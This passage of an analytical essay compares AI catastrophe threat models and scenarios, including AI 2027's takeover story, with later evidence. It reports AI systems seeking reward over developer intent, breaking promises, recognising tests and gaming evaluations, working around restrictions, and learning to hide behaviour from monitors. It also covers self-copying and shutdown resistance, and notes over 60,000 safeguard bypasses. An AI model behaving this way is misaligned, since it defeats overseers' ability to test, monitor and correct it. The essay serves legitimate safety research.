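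Narayanan and Kapoor have since told a kind of story themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that keeping dangerous abilities out of general reach works for at most a few months, because openly available models follow so closely behind the best ones. To extend that delay, they say, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to capable closed ones, then perhaps what researchers may publish. In their story, someone finally finds a cheaper way to train models, and the controls fail anyway. They ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop. This is very close to the test that the AI Futures Project recommends. The conjunction rule applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's story as much as to any other.

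### What a story is still good for

Under the conjunction rule, adding details to a story can't make it more likely, so a detailed story makes a poor forecast. The experiments give another reason not to treat a story as evidence of how likely catastrophe is. Christiano's story may leave a reader more worried only because its parts fit together well. For the same reason, a government would be making a mistake if it prepared only for the events of one story, however convincing.

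A story can still show that something is possible. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, establishing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. Christiano's story, for example, challenges the claim that AI systems could never take over while every instrument still reported good news. Anyone defending that claim has to find a step in the story that couldn't happen, because showing that the whole sequence is unlikely doesn't show that it's impossible.

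Planning for several futures also takes stories, because nobody can test a policy against a future that no one has described. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science, the British government's science office, combined six major uncertainties into five contrasting narratives so that officials could test policies against them. It expects the real future to contain elements of each. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The stories don't have to be probable, but they have to differ in ways that matter to the policy.

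Whether to include a detail depends on how much it lowers the story's probability and what it adds. The DeepMind researcher who defended deception as part of the team's threat model wanted details that keep most of a story's probability and suggest a solution. Suppose that 70 percent of the futures in some class involve a system trained on human approval. Including that detail excludes the other 30 percent, but it gives researchers a reason to work on how people judge AI systems. Adding the name of the company and the year of the disaster would exclude nearly all the remaining futures without changing what anyone should do. An author can still include such details to make the story easier to follow, as Cotra did with Magma and Alex, as long as nobody mistakes them for part of the claim.

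## How the stories compare with what has happened

Christiano's stories have no dates, so nobody can say whether events are ahead of them or behind. Daniel Kokotajlo has written two stories with dates, and enough time has passed to check most of the first and the opening of the second.

### A story from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, for a workshop on vignettes, which are detailed accounts of how the future might go. He first wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking 2022 as given, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most storytellers choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it, which is not how the real future comes about. He thought Christiano's stories came close to what was needed, but he wanted them to include dates, durations and numbers.

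He often had to write down something he found implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. He expected the world to depart from the story quickly, and he challenged anyone who criticized him for that to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

Kokotajlo wrote his story more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but not very useful. By 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within about a year. In 2025 developers focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before they answer. They also combine models into what he calls bureaucracies, in which some models do parts of a job for others. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

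In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo says he looked at existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was. A network that predicts text can be made to write it, then to write notes to itself as it works, then to act as an agent. He thinks he was lucky to get the years nearly right. He and his interviewer also discussed the predictions he got wrong. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later worked with him, had listed some of these in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

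| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024: the US and China are in a full-on battle over chips, with export controls | The US restricted chip exports in late 2022 |
| 2024: new factories start to end the chip shortage | The shortage generally got worse |
| 2025: AI plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, as well as human experts | A program called Cicero played well in 2022, against people who didn't know it was a program |
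| 2025: developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | This largely happened |
| 2026: assistants become useful, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Both happened, and Kokotajlo puts the number of people in the billions |
| 2026: AI propaganda has split the Internet into political territories | This largely failed to happen |

A reader had already graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

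| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That makes 19 of 35 claims wholly right. The share falls from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third, as expected when each year builds on the one before. The grades are rough, since the reader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the claims were easy to get right, such as the one that hype was building in 2022, but others were harder. For example, Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a commenter pointed to one that year with an estimated 3 × 10²⁵.

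Because a conjunction of many claims is less likely to be true than any one of them, the story as a whole was nearly certain to turn out false, and it did. Grading the claims one at a time still shows where Kokotajlo's picture of the world was good. The reader thought the technical claims had held up better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do.

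Kokotajlo's largest miss was on propaganda. In 2021 he saw technology companies openly steering political discussion, and he expected the trend to continue. He thinks they stopped because it became unfashionable. He is still unsure how far off he was, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He did better on a smaller point about safety research. In his story, researchers in 2025 set up situations in which an AI system could gain by treachery, get confusing results and argue about what they mean. His interviewer thought this had happened a lot.

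The story stops just before the part that matters most for existential risk. Kokotajlo later explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over, which he found difficult to write about, so he published the earlier years first and never finished. Readers have therefore been able to check its development model, but it contains almost no risk model. It is also a single story by one author, and people remember it because its predictions did well. When his interviewer asked how far this record should move her towards his later views, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either".

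### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, does include the takeover. He published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland explains the scenario in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

AI 2027 describes AI development as a feedback loop in which better systems do better research, which produces better systems. A fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By early 2026 its systems make software progress 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. Early in 2027 they almost fully automate coding, and China steals a copy. OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

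The system starts out as a network that predicts text. OpenBrain then trains it to follow a written list of principles and to complete tasks. During training it picks up drives that help it score well, such as drives to understand its task clearly and to present its results in the best light. The company's researchers can't tell whether it is really honest or has only learned to be honest about things they can check.

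In the story, the systems at first do things people didn't want, then develop goals of their own as training goes on. The authors made themselves choose a particular goal, so they had the systems come to value things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, because any exact guess about an AI system's goals is likely to be wrong.

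The company then notices signs that its systems are sabotaging alignment research, and an employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits in two.

In the first ending, the race continues. The AI systems design successors that share their goals, and people put those successors to work throughout the company and the government. In 2028, robots start building more robots. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a treaty that seems to end the arms race, but both systems are misaligned. They wait until they can survive without people, then kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the second ending, the company takes a few extra months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, though nobody can be sure of that at the time.

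The writers thought the first ending more likely. They also tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make one seem realistic. Garfinkel hoped for this kind of discovery when he asked people to write their arguments down, though the difficulty could reflect the writers' limited imagination as well as political constraints.

*AI 2027* is a complete story in the sense Shah asked for. The system that takes over in 2030 descends from the one OpenBrain trains in 2025, and *AI 2027* has to explain how each step follows from the last.

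### The dates

The year in the title was not quite a forecast. When the authors began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do essentially all human work, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive earlier or later. By publication, his median had moved later. The other authors thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with expecting a later date overall.

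Their dates have since moved in both directions. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. After news stories about the change, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) to correct misunderstandings about it. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

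In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project also graded its own story and found that the things it could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative claims were on schedule. At that pace, OpenBrain's progress from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

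A single percentage hides large differences between predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the story has scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. But OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories changes the overall figure to 75 percent, but nearly half of those predictions concern computing power.

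Some of the successes of *AI 2027* deserve little credit, as its writers admit. Its description of how companies train a model on a list of principles was already accurate when it was published. *AI 2027* was wrong about the race, since it put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals and the leading American companies were within about two months of one another. By mid-2026 the writers had raised their estimate of overall progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the story's pace. They also counted as a miss that China, which has combined its AI companies into one national effort by that point in the story, had not done so.

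### titotal's criticism

The sharpest criticism of the dates came from the blogger titotal. The forecast was based partly on time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Time horizons had been doubling at a fairly steady rate, but the forecast gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the one before.

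That assumption has a strange consequence. Suppose that the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. Then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite in month 50, whatever its starting value. A system that can handle only one-second tasks would reach century-long tasks in about 48 months. One that starts with hour-long tasks, 3,600 times longer, would get there only four or five months sooner. If the horizon instead doubled every five months, the longer start would bring that date forward by 59 months. So the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on what AI can do today.

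titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, found other problems too and thought that most of the objections survived a revision that Lifland made while titotal was writing. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that they had made some mistakes and explained parts of the model badly, and they paid titotal $500. They rejected the main conclusion. They still considered it a serious possibility that AI would outperform human programmers by 2027, though Lifland later added that the corrections might move their median a good deal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised both sides for an exchange that had made the model less wrong.

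There is a case for assuming that later doublings are easier, since someone who can run a ten-year project needs few new skills to run a twenty-year one. But this assumption concerns time horizons far beyond the data, and the data so far don't settle it. When the team checked coding time horizons in early 2026, they were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model from April 2025, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally shown to the public, which contained an error. Whether growth was on schedule or about a third slower therefore depends on which of the team's projections is used.

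titotal's criticism applies to the date, and the risk model doesn't need 2027. If OpenBrain automated its research in 2032, the committee would face the same vote. A later date would still matter a great deal, since it would leave five more years for alignment research and for governments to prepare.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Everything else in *AI 2027* depends on the feedback loop, and in late 2026 an outside group was able to look for it inside a company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks had recently been rising 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October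 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

*AI 2027* also gives a figure of 1.9, for the end of 2026, but the match is a coincidence. Its figure compares software research done with AI to the same research done by people alone, while METR's compares all progress, whatever its cause, with an earlier period.

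METR's figure can be roughly converted for comparison with the 1.9 in the story. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure is 0.72. If half of the earlier progress came from software research and half from more computing power, which AI assistants don't speed up, then the software half grew from 0.5 to 1.22, making it 2.4 times as fast. But when METR included models from other developers, its overall figure fell to 1.4, and the same calculation gives about 1.6. The two results lie on either side of 1.9. The AI Futures Project had judged this part of the story to be behind schedule in its grading earlier in the year, so progress may have caught up since then.

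The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. It also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

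AI progress can speed up while catastrophic risk stays low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The acceleration supports the first half of *AI 2027*, but it does not settle whether the systems that do the research will acquire goals of their own.

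### How companies build the systems

The older stories give no schedule, but they describe how people will build AGI, and one can compare those descriptions with the leading systems of late 2026. To build these systems, companies first train a large network to predict text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning to train it on many kinds of task, especially mathematics, programming and web research, where a program can often check the answer. People use the resulting model as an agent, which may work alone or in a group, with one copy assigning the work and another reviewing it.

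Shah's 2021 sketch, in which networks pick up general skills from many different tasks, fits what has happened well. This is partly because it has little detail. It includes no companies or training stages, so few developments could have contradicted it.

Cotra's story is much more specific. In it, a company called Magma trains a system called Alex by prediction, then imitation, then reward, which is close to what companies do. Cotra was also right that the system would learn a lot about its own training. But Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run and keeps it in the laboratory until it is ready, while real companies release a new version every few months and often build several on one base network. Cotra said she expected the real world to differ from her story here. The difference matters for her argument because each release gives people a chance to catch a problem while the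 system is still too weak to do much harm.

The source of reward has also changed. Alex gets many of its rewards from people, and Cotra's argument depends on their errors of judgement. Much of today's reward comes from automatic graders, which don't have human prejudices but have other flaws. For example, a program may pass every test and still be wrong. Cotra's argument still applies, because it needs only a flawed grader and a system that can predict its flaws.

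It is harder to say whether companies make only the naive safety effort that Cotra assumed. Anthropic let outside evaluators study its internal data for eleven weeks, which Magma, the company in Cotra's story, doesn't do. But the evaluators were there to measure the speed of research, which doesn't by itself make a system safer.

Byrnes's agent least resembles what companies have built. Leading systems don't have a separate value function and planner that an engineer could identify, and they learn first from an enormous amount of human text instead of learning everything through reward. Byrnes also assumed that the agent would keep learning after release, which Kokotajlo, in his interview with Asterisk, lists among the changes still to come. But Byrnes was right that researchers would keep using simple rewards, such as points for correct answers to mathematics problems. Companies have made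 much of their recent progress this way.

He has since said that his threat model is about a different sort of AI. The mismatch therefore doesn't refute that model, but it does mean that his account of how such an agent goes wrong is still untested at anything like the scale he had in mind.

### Does training produce systems that aim at the reward?

Cotra argued that a system which aims at approval will outscore an honest one wherever the graders make mistakes, so training will favour it. In 2022 nobody could test this on a leading system. It is hard to test because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, told the two apart by changing what the system believes about its grader.

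The experimenters made up two sets of documents, thousands in all, including style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The experimenters trained one copy of a model on each set and compared how the two copies wrote code. They put the preferences in training documents rather than in a prompt because a capable model may recognize a test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

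The two authorities' wishes must conflict. In early trials the documents described only one authority's wishes, and the models assumed that everybody else wanted the same thing, so a model that copied the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

To measure the result, let *R*₁ be how often a model uses some style when the grader likes it and the other authority doesn't, and *R*₂ how often it uses that style when their preferences are reversed. The gap is

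Δ = ln[*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)].

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms allow a fair comparison between styles that are common anyway and rare ones.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They then took four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a long run of reward training, before any safety training. They retrained each copy in 36 versions, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more and more as reward training went on. When the documents set users against leadership and left the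 grader out, the gap changed comparatively little.

Coding styles are harmless, so they repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding styles. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool.

| Saved copy of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap (Δ) |
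|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both cases the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late copy kept its word when it thought honesty would score well, even though the documents said its developers preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

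The group also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had rewarded for cheating on programming tests. The effect of beliefs about the grader on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that they had learned something broader than those tricks.

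This is the best evidence so far for the mechanism in Cotra's story, but it comes from a single training run, and the copies tested had not had the safety training a company would add before release. The tasks were mostly short and simple. On two of the four main coding tests the trend was weaker or mixed, and the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked. The group examined several other explanations, such as later copies being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for the results.

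The experiment can't show why the late copy cares about the grader. It might aim for a high score for its own sake, or have another goal and have learned that low scores lead to retraining. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both. Cotra thought either kind of system might seize power, but Shah's objection about short training tasks applies mainly to the first kind.

Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late copies wrote about graders at nearly the same rate, in 30 to 32 percent of cases. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

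### Why variety might not help

Engineers' standard remedy for a system that learns the wrong lesson is to vary its training. If the coin is somewhere new in every game, a network can't succeed just by running to the right. Shah had proposed searching for such cases and training on them.

Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail against reward-seeking. A system that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will earn high reward in a new environment too, so training has nothing to penalize. They describe this as a general strategy that scores well in many environments, and expect further reward training to make models more likely to find it.

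Variety in the training environments could even strengthen the tendency to work out what the grader will reward. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 rounds of training. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward up to 1,000 times if the rounds are divided equally among 10 environments, but only 10 times if they are divided among 1,000. Working out what the grader will reward can succeed in all 10,000 rounds either way. Variety therefore favors general strategies over narrow tricks. Trying to do what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so the outcome depends on how often the graders reward something else.

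If they often do, a company that varied its training tasks to stop its systems from running to the right could also strengthen the tendency that Cotra feared. To avoid this, it would have to improve the graders as well. The counting is only an argument, though, and the o3 experiment doesn't test it, because it followed one run and didn't compare more varied training with less.

### From a mechanism to a catastrophe

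Some of the evidence comes from agents in use rather than from experiments. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had taken actions nobody intended, in some cases by working around restrictions. Such incidents show that agents can misbehave despite everything a company does before deploying them, but they don't show why. An agent that is too persistent about finishing its task may do the same things as one that seeks reward, and neither has to be seeking power.

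The incidents also fit more than one forecast. In 2021 Byrnes expected a series of worsening accidents. Garfinkel expected early systems to get caught misbehaving, which would give people time to respond. A few months of incidents aren't enough to tell which forecast is right, because the two differ on what happens later. A system of the kind Byrnes now describes, which waits until it is confident of success, wouldn't appear in a list of incidents.

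For the takeover Cotra describes to happen, reward training has to make systems care about their graders, and the o3 experiment suggests that it can. The systems then have to keep that tendency through safety training, extend it to plans that take months or years, and be able to defeat everyone who tries to stop them. There is little evidence either way on these later steps.

How much the evidence for the first step should worry anyone depends on how surprising it would be in a world where things turn out well. Take a reader who gives Cotra's catastrophe a probability of 5 percent and thinks that, if it is coming, an experiment like this one has a 90 percent chance of finding reward-seeking. If the same finding has a 60 percent chance in a world without the catastrophe, the reader's probability should rise to

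(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7 percent.

If the chance of seeing this evidence in a safe world is only 20 percent, the estimated risk should rise to 19 percent. Shah had already said that companies might well accidentally train systems to deceive, and he still didn't expect a takeover, so he has little reason to change his mind. Someone who had been reassured because chatbots seem honest has more reason to reconsider.

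### What would count against the stories

A story that fits every possible result can't help anyone choose between policies or research projects. Tests could show most of these stories to be wrong, though nobody can run the tests for several of them yet.

| Story | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Cotra's Alex | Companies train systems on long tasks with flawed graders, and systems that can see the flaws don't exploit them |
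| Shah's "bad generalization" | In unfamiliar situations, systems lose their skill along with the intended aim, or stop and ask |
| Shah's search for a planner | Systems run year-long projects better than people do and never try to gain resources the projects don't need |
| Byrnes's agent | Someone builds an agent that keeps learning from reward, and ordinary debugging keeps it open to correction |
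| Christiano's flawed measurements | Researchers hide known faults in AI systems' work, and overseers go on finding them as the systems improve |
| Critch's production web | Firms that keep people in charge hold their own against fully automated rivals |
| *AI 2027* | A company automates nearly all of its coding, and its models improve no faster than before |

Researchers could start testing Cotra's story now by repeating the o3 experiment on other training runs and on longer tasks. A null result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the documents had not worked on it. The result would be stronger evidence if the same documents still exposed a model deliberately trained to cheat. If companies decided not to race, they would prevent the catastrophe Cotra describes,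 but that would not refute her, because she argued only about what would happen if they did race.

Testing Christiano's story requires planted faults. A fall in the number of discovered frauds would prove nothing, because in his story the number also falls once the systems have learned to fool the inspectors.

*AI 2027* may be the first of the stories to be tested. METR's figures support it for now, but Anthropic's engineers haven't handed over all their work to AI, and the story depends on what happens after they do. If a company automates its coding and progress speeds up only a little, because experiments still need scarce chips and time to run, then the story is wrong to predict a leap to superintelligence in a single year. The misaligned systems might still arrive, but more slowly, and the committee would have more than a few months to decide what to do about them.

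## Do threat models change what people do?

Shah proposed judging a piece of research by how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe story. That test leaves out what would have happened without the research. Suppose a project lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 8 percent, but there is a 75 percent chance that someone else would have done the same work in time. On average, the project then accounts for only a quarter of the reduction, or half a percentage point. Threat models likewise matter in practice only if they lead people to do something they would not have done otherwise, or to do it sooner.

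*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* sorts existential risks from AI into concrete scenarios, and suggests that people working on alignment may want to have in mind a specific scenario they are trying to prevent. Many researchers do have one, but it is harder to tell whether it changed their work.

### From a story to a remedy

In Cotra's story, Alex learns enough about its own training to behave well whenever Magma tests it. This was conjecture in 2022, but part of it has since come true. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that some leading AI systems can recognize a test and change their behaviour because of it. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results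 were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

Researchers are working on ways to remove the clues that give a test away, design tests that are harder to game, watch for suspicious behaviour during the test, and add controls that a system would struggle to evade even if it recognised the test. In this case the story came first, followed by an observation that fits it and then by work on remedies.

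Some of this would probably have happened without the story. A company that sells AI needs tests that predict how its product will behave, and Claude mentioned the tests in text that anyone could read. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on AI risk from the website Nintil, describes an older case. A researcher simulating evolution periodically paused the simulation, tested the digital organisms and removed those that copied themselves too fast. The organisms evolved to hide their speed during the test and kept copying themselves quickly the rest of the time. The researcher noticed and eventually found a fix without any story about AI taking over the world.

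The o3 experiment is better evidence that threat models matter. Nobody would have found its result by accident, because the experimenters had to invent thousands of documents to look for a mechanism that Cotra had described four years earlier. Threat models seem to have had more influence on work like this, where researchers have to search for a problem, than on work that addresses problems found in ordinary use.

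It is unclear whether the remedies have made Cotra's story less likely. Nobody knows how reliably a more capable system could tell a well-designed test from real work, so nobody can yet give the number that Shah's standard requires.

### DeepMind's plan

Shah has since helped apply his method to a whole research programme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Neel Nanda, who asked in 2021 why people had written so little about concrete threat models, is a co-author. The plan covers neural networks that perform at least as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It rests on four assumptions about how AGI will arrive, and the paper explains what each one implies for research.

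| Assumption | What follows for research |
|---|---|
| Nothing fundamental limits AI to human ability | People can't supervise such systems alone, so AI has to help with the supervision |
| Powerful AI may plausibly arrive by 2030 | Researchers should prefer methods that companies can quickly add to their present training |
| AI may speed up AI research, which produces better AI | There may be little time to react to problems, so AI may have to do more of the safety work |
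| Abilities won't jump far ahead when computing power and research effort grow gradually | Researchers can test their methods on each generation, and can leave far more capable systems for later |

The team's last assumption is only that a small increase in computing power or research effort will not produce an enormous increase in AI's abilities. Those abilities may still grow very quickly in a given year if computing power and research effort do.

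When AGI is expected to arrive can determine which safety method is the better choice. Some methods might offer general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are rougher but ready sooner. Suppose AGI is expected by 2030. A guarantee would remove 90 percent of the risk but has a 20 percent chance of being ready by then, while a rough method would remove 40 percent and would certainly be ready. The guarantee would remove 18 percent on average, so the rough method is better. If AGI were decades away and the guarantee had an 80 percent chance of being ready, it would remove 72 percent on average and would be the better choice.

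The team derives two lines of defence from these assumptions. The first is to train a model with the right aims, using AI to help people judge its work and searching for the situations in which it most needs correcting. The second is to assume that this has failed and treat the model as an untrusted employee, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. The team warns that companies may not want to train the model on the monitor's output, because it could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it, as Christiano's factories learned to hide theirs from auditors.

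It is hard to tell whether the assumptions produced the research or the research came first. In 2021 Shah was already recommending that researchers look inside networks and search for situations in which the networks generalize badly. A team that is good at such work has some reason to favour assumptions under which the work is useful. The assumptions explain what the team left out more clearly than what it chose to study. The team postponed work on goal drift, in which a system's aims change over time, and on the new risks that superintelligence might bring. Byrnes's agent, which might value people for seven years and then stop, therefore falls largely outside the plan. Critch's production web also falls largely outside it, because the team thinks an AI developer can do little by itself about harms from competition among many companies.

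These omissions are a drawback of choosing one picture of the future, but a team that tried to cover every picture would have no basis for choosing its projects. The plan also contains no detailed story of a catastrophe. It groups dangers mainly by whether a person or an AI system has bad intentions, since that determines which defences apply. The plan therefore relies mainly on its development model, which fits Shah's earlier view that development models are crucial and risk models only important.

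### From threat models to thresholds

Companies also use threat models to decide whether a system is safe to release. The procedure is most developed for misuse, and in the DeepMind plan it goes roughly like this:

1. The company describes how a particular kind of attacker could use AI to cause severe harm, and how much harm would result.
2. It works out which abilities the attacker would need from the AI.
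3. It writes tests for those abilities and decides what score would make the harm possible. This is the capability threshold.
4. If the system scores below the threshold, the company argues that the system isn't able to give enough help.
5. If the system may be above it, the company adds safeguards. It can train the system to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, restrict who may use it and protect it from theft.
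6. A separate team tries to defeat the safeguards. Real attackers might put in more effort, so this team gets extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.
7. The company uses the results to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

The arguments in the fourth and seventh steps are safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

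Biological weapons show how far companies had gone down this list by the middle of 2026. The threat is that AI will give untrained people help that only an expert could give before. Researchers measure this with uplift studies, which compare people who use AI for a task with people who don't. Casper and Mindermann report that the best models had become better than PhD-level specialists at helping with virology lab protocols, and that several developers could no longer use their tests to rule out a high risk. Those developers can't use the argument in the fourth step any more and have to rely on their safeguards.

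The evidence for safeguards is weaker. In one large competition, people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. Shah and colleagues say that a test team's attacks can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to access, but that more research is needed to connect this to the overall risk. Other developers were about to release similarly capable models for anyone to download. The last three steps hardly apply to those models, because users can remove the safeguards.

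Companies might have added some safeguards even without threat models, to avoid scandal. But they probably wouldn't have measured how much a model helps with virology unless they had imagined someone misusing it. Casper and Mindermann note that regulations and companies' own commitments now require risk assessments, and that the results can determine whether a company may deploy a system that cost billions of dollars.

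Companies can change the thresholds, however, and some revised their safety frameworks when their models crossed the old thresholds or when new regulations took effect. A revision may reflect better knowledge or only commercial pressure. Outsiders can use the threat model to check the reason, because a company that raises a threshold should be able to say which step of the attack now looks harder.

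A threshold is useful as a warning only if a company's models cross it before they become dangerous, so crossing one doesn't show that a system is dangerous, either. That is why METR could accept the low estimate of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's 2026 risk report and still find it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

The threat models behind misuse thresholds are closer to those in computer security than to the complete stories Shah asked for. They are much easier to turn into rules because they describe what an attacker could do with an existing product, which the company can test without a theory of how AGI comes about.

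### Loss of control

It is harder to write rules for a system that might escape human control, because nobody can observe the whole course of events in advance. Casper and Mindermann define loss of control as AI operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. They say that assessing the risk is still much more prediction than empirical science.

Researchers have begun to measure some of the abilities such an escape would require. They test whether a system can copy itself to another computer, resist shutdown or improve the software around it. The results depend on the model, its tools, its environment and its budget. Casper and Mindermann treat them as early evidence about individual abilities, not as evidence that present systems could cause a full loss of control.

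To judge the overall risk from separate abilities, somebody has to describe how they would fit together. A system that can copy itself still needs a computer to run on, a way to pay for it and a reason to go there. Some agents can already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and people may deliberately release highly independent ones. The Singapore document mentions a fear that such agents could become like invasive species on the Internet. This could happen without the agents deceiving anyone about their aims, so a test for deception would miss the danger.

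Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have structured methods for analysing accidents that haven't happened yet, but few people use them to assess AI. Incidents have had a more visible effect on priorities. The 2026 document adds society's resilience to AI failures as a fourth main area of research, alongside assessment, development and control, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

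More stories would not have stopped many of those incidents. Casper and Mindermann say that developers could probably have prevented some of them with methods they already had, and that companies need stronger incentives to use those methods. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch that GPT-4o had become so flattering that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users. Christiano and Cotra had been writing publicly for years about systems that learn to please people, but someone at the company still has to write the test and delay the release if the model fails.

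Scenario exercises are meant to help officials by letting them practise a decision before they have to make it. The British government's science office has published scenarios for officials, but publication doesn't show that the scenarios changed any policy, and neither does alarm among participants. To test this fairly, someone would have to compare the later decisions of officials who took part in an exercise with those of similar officials who received a briefing with the same facts but no story.

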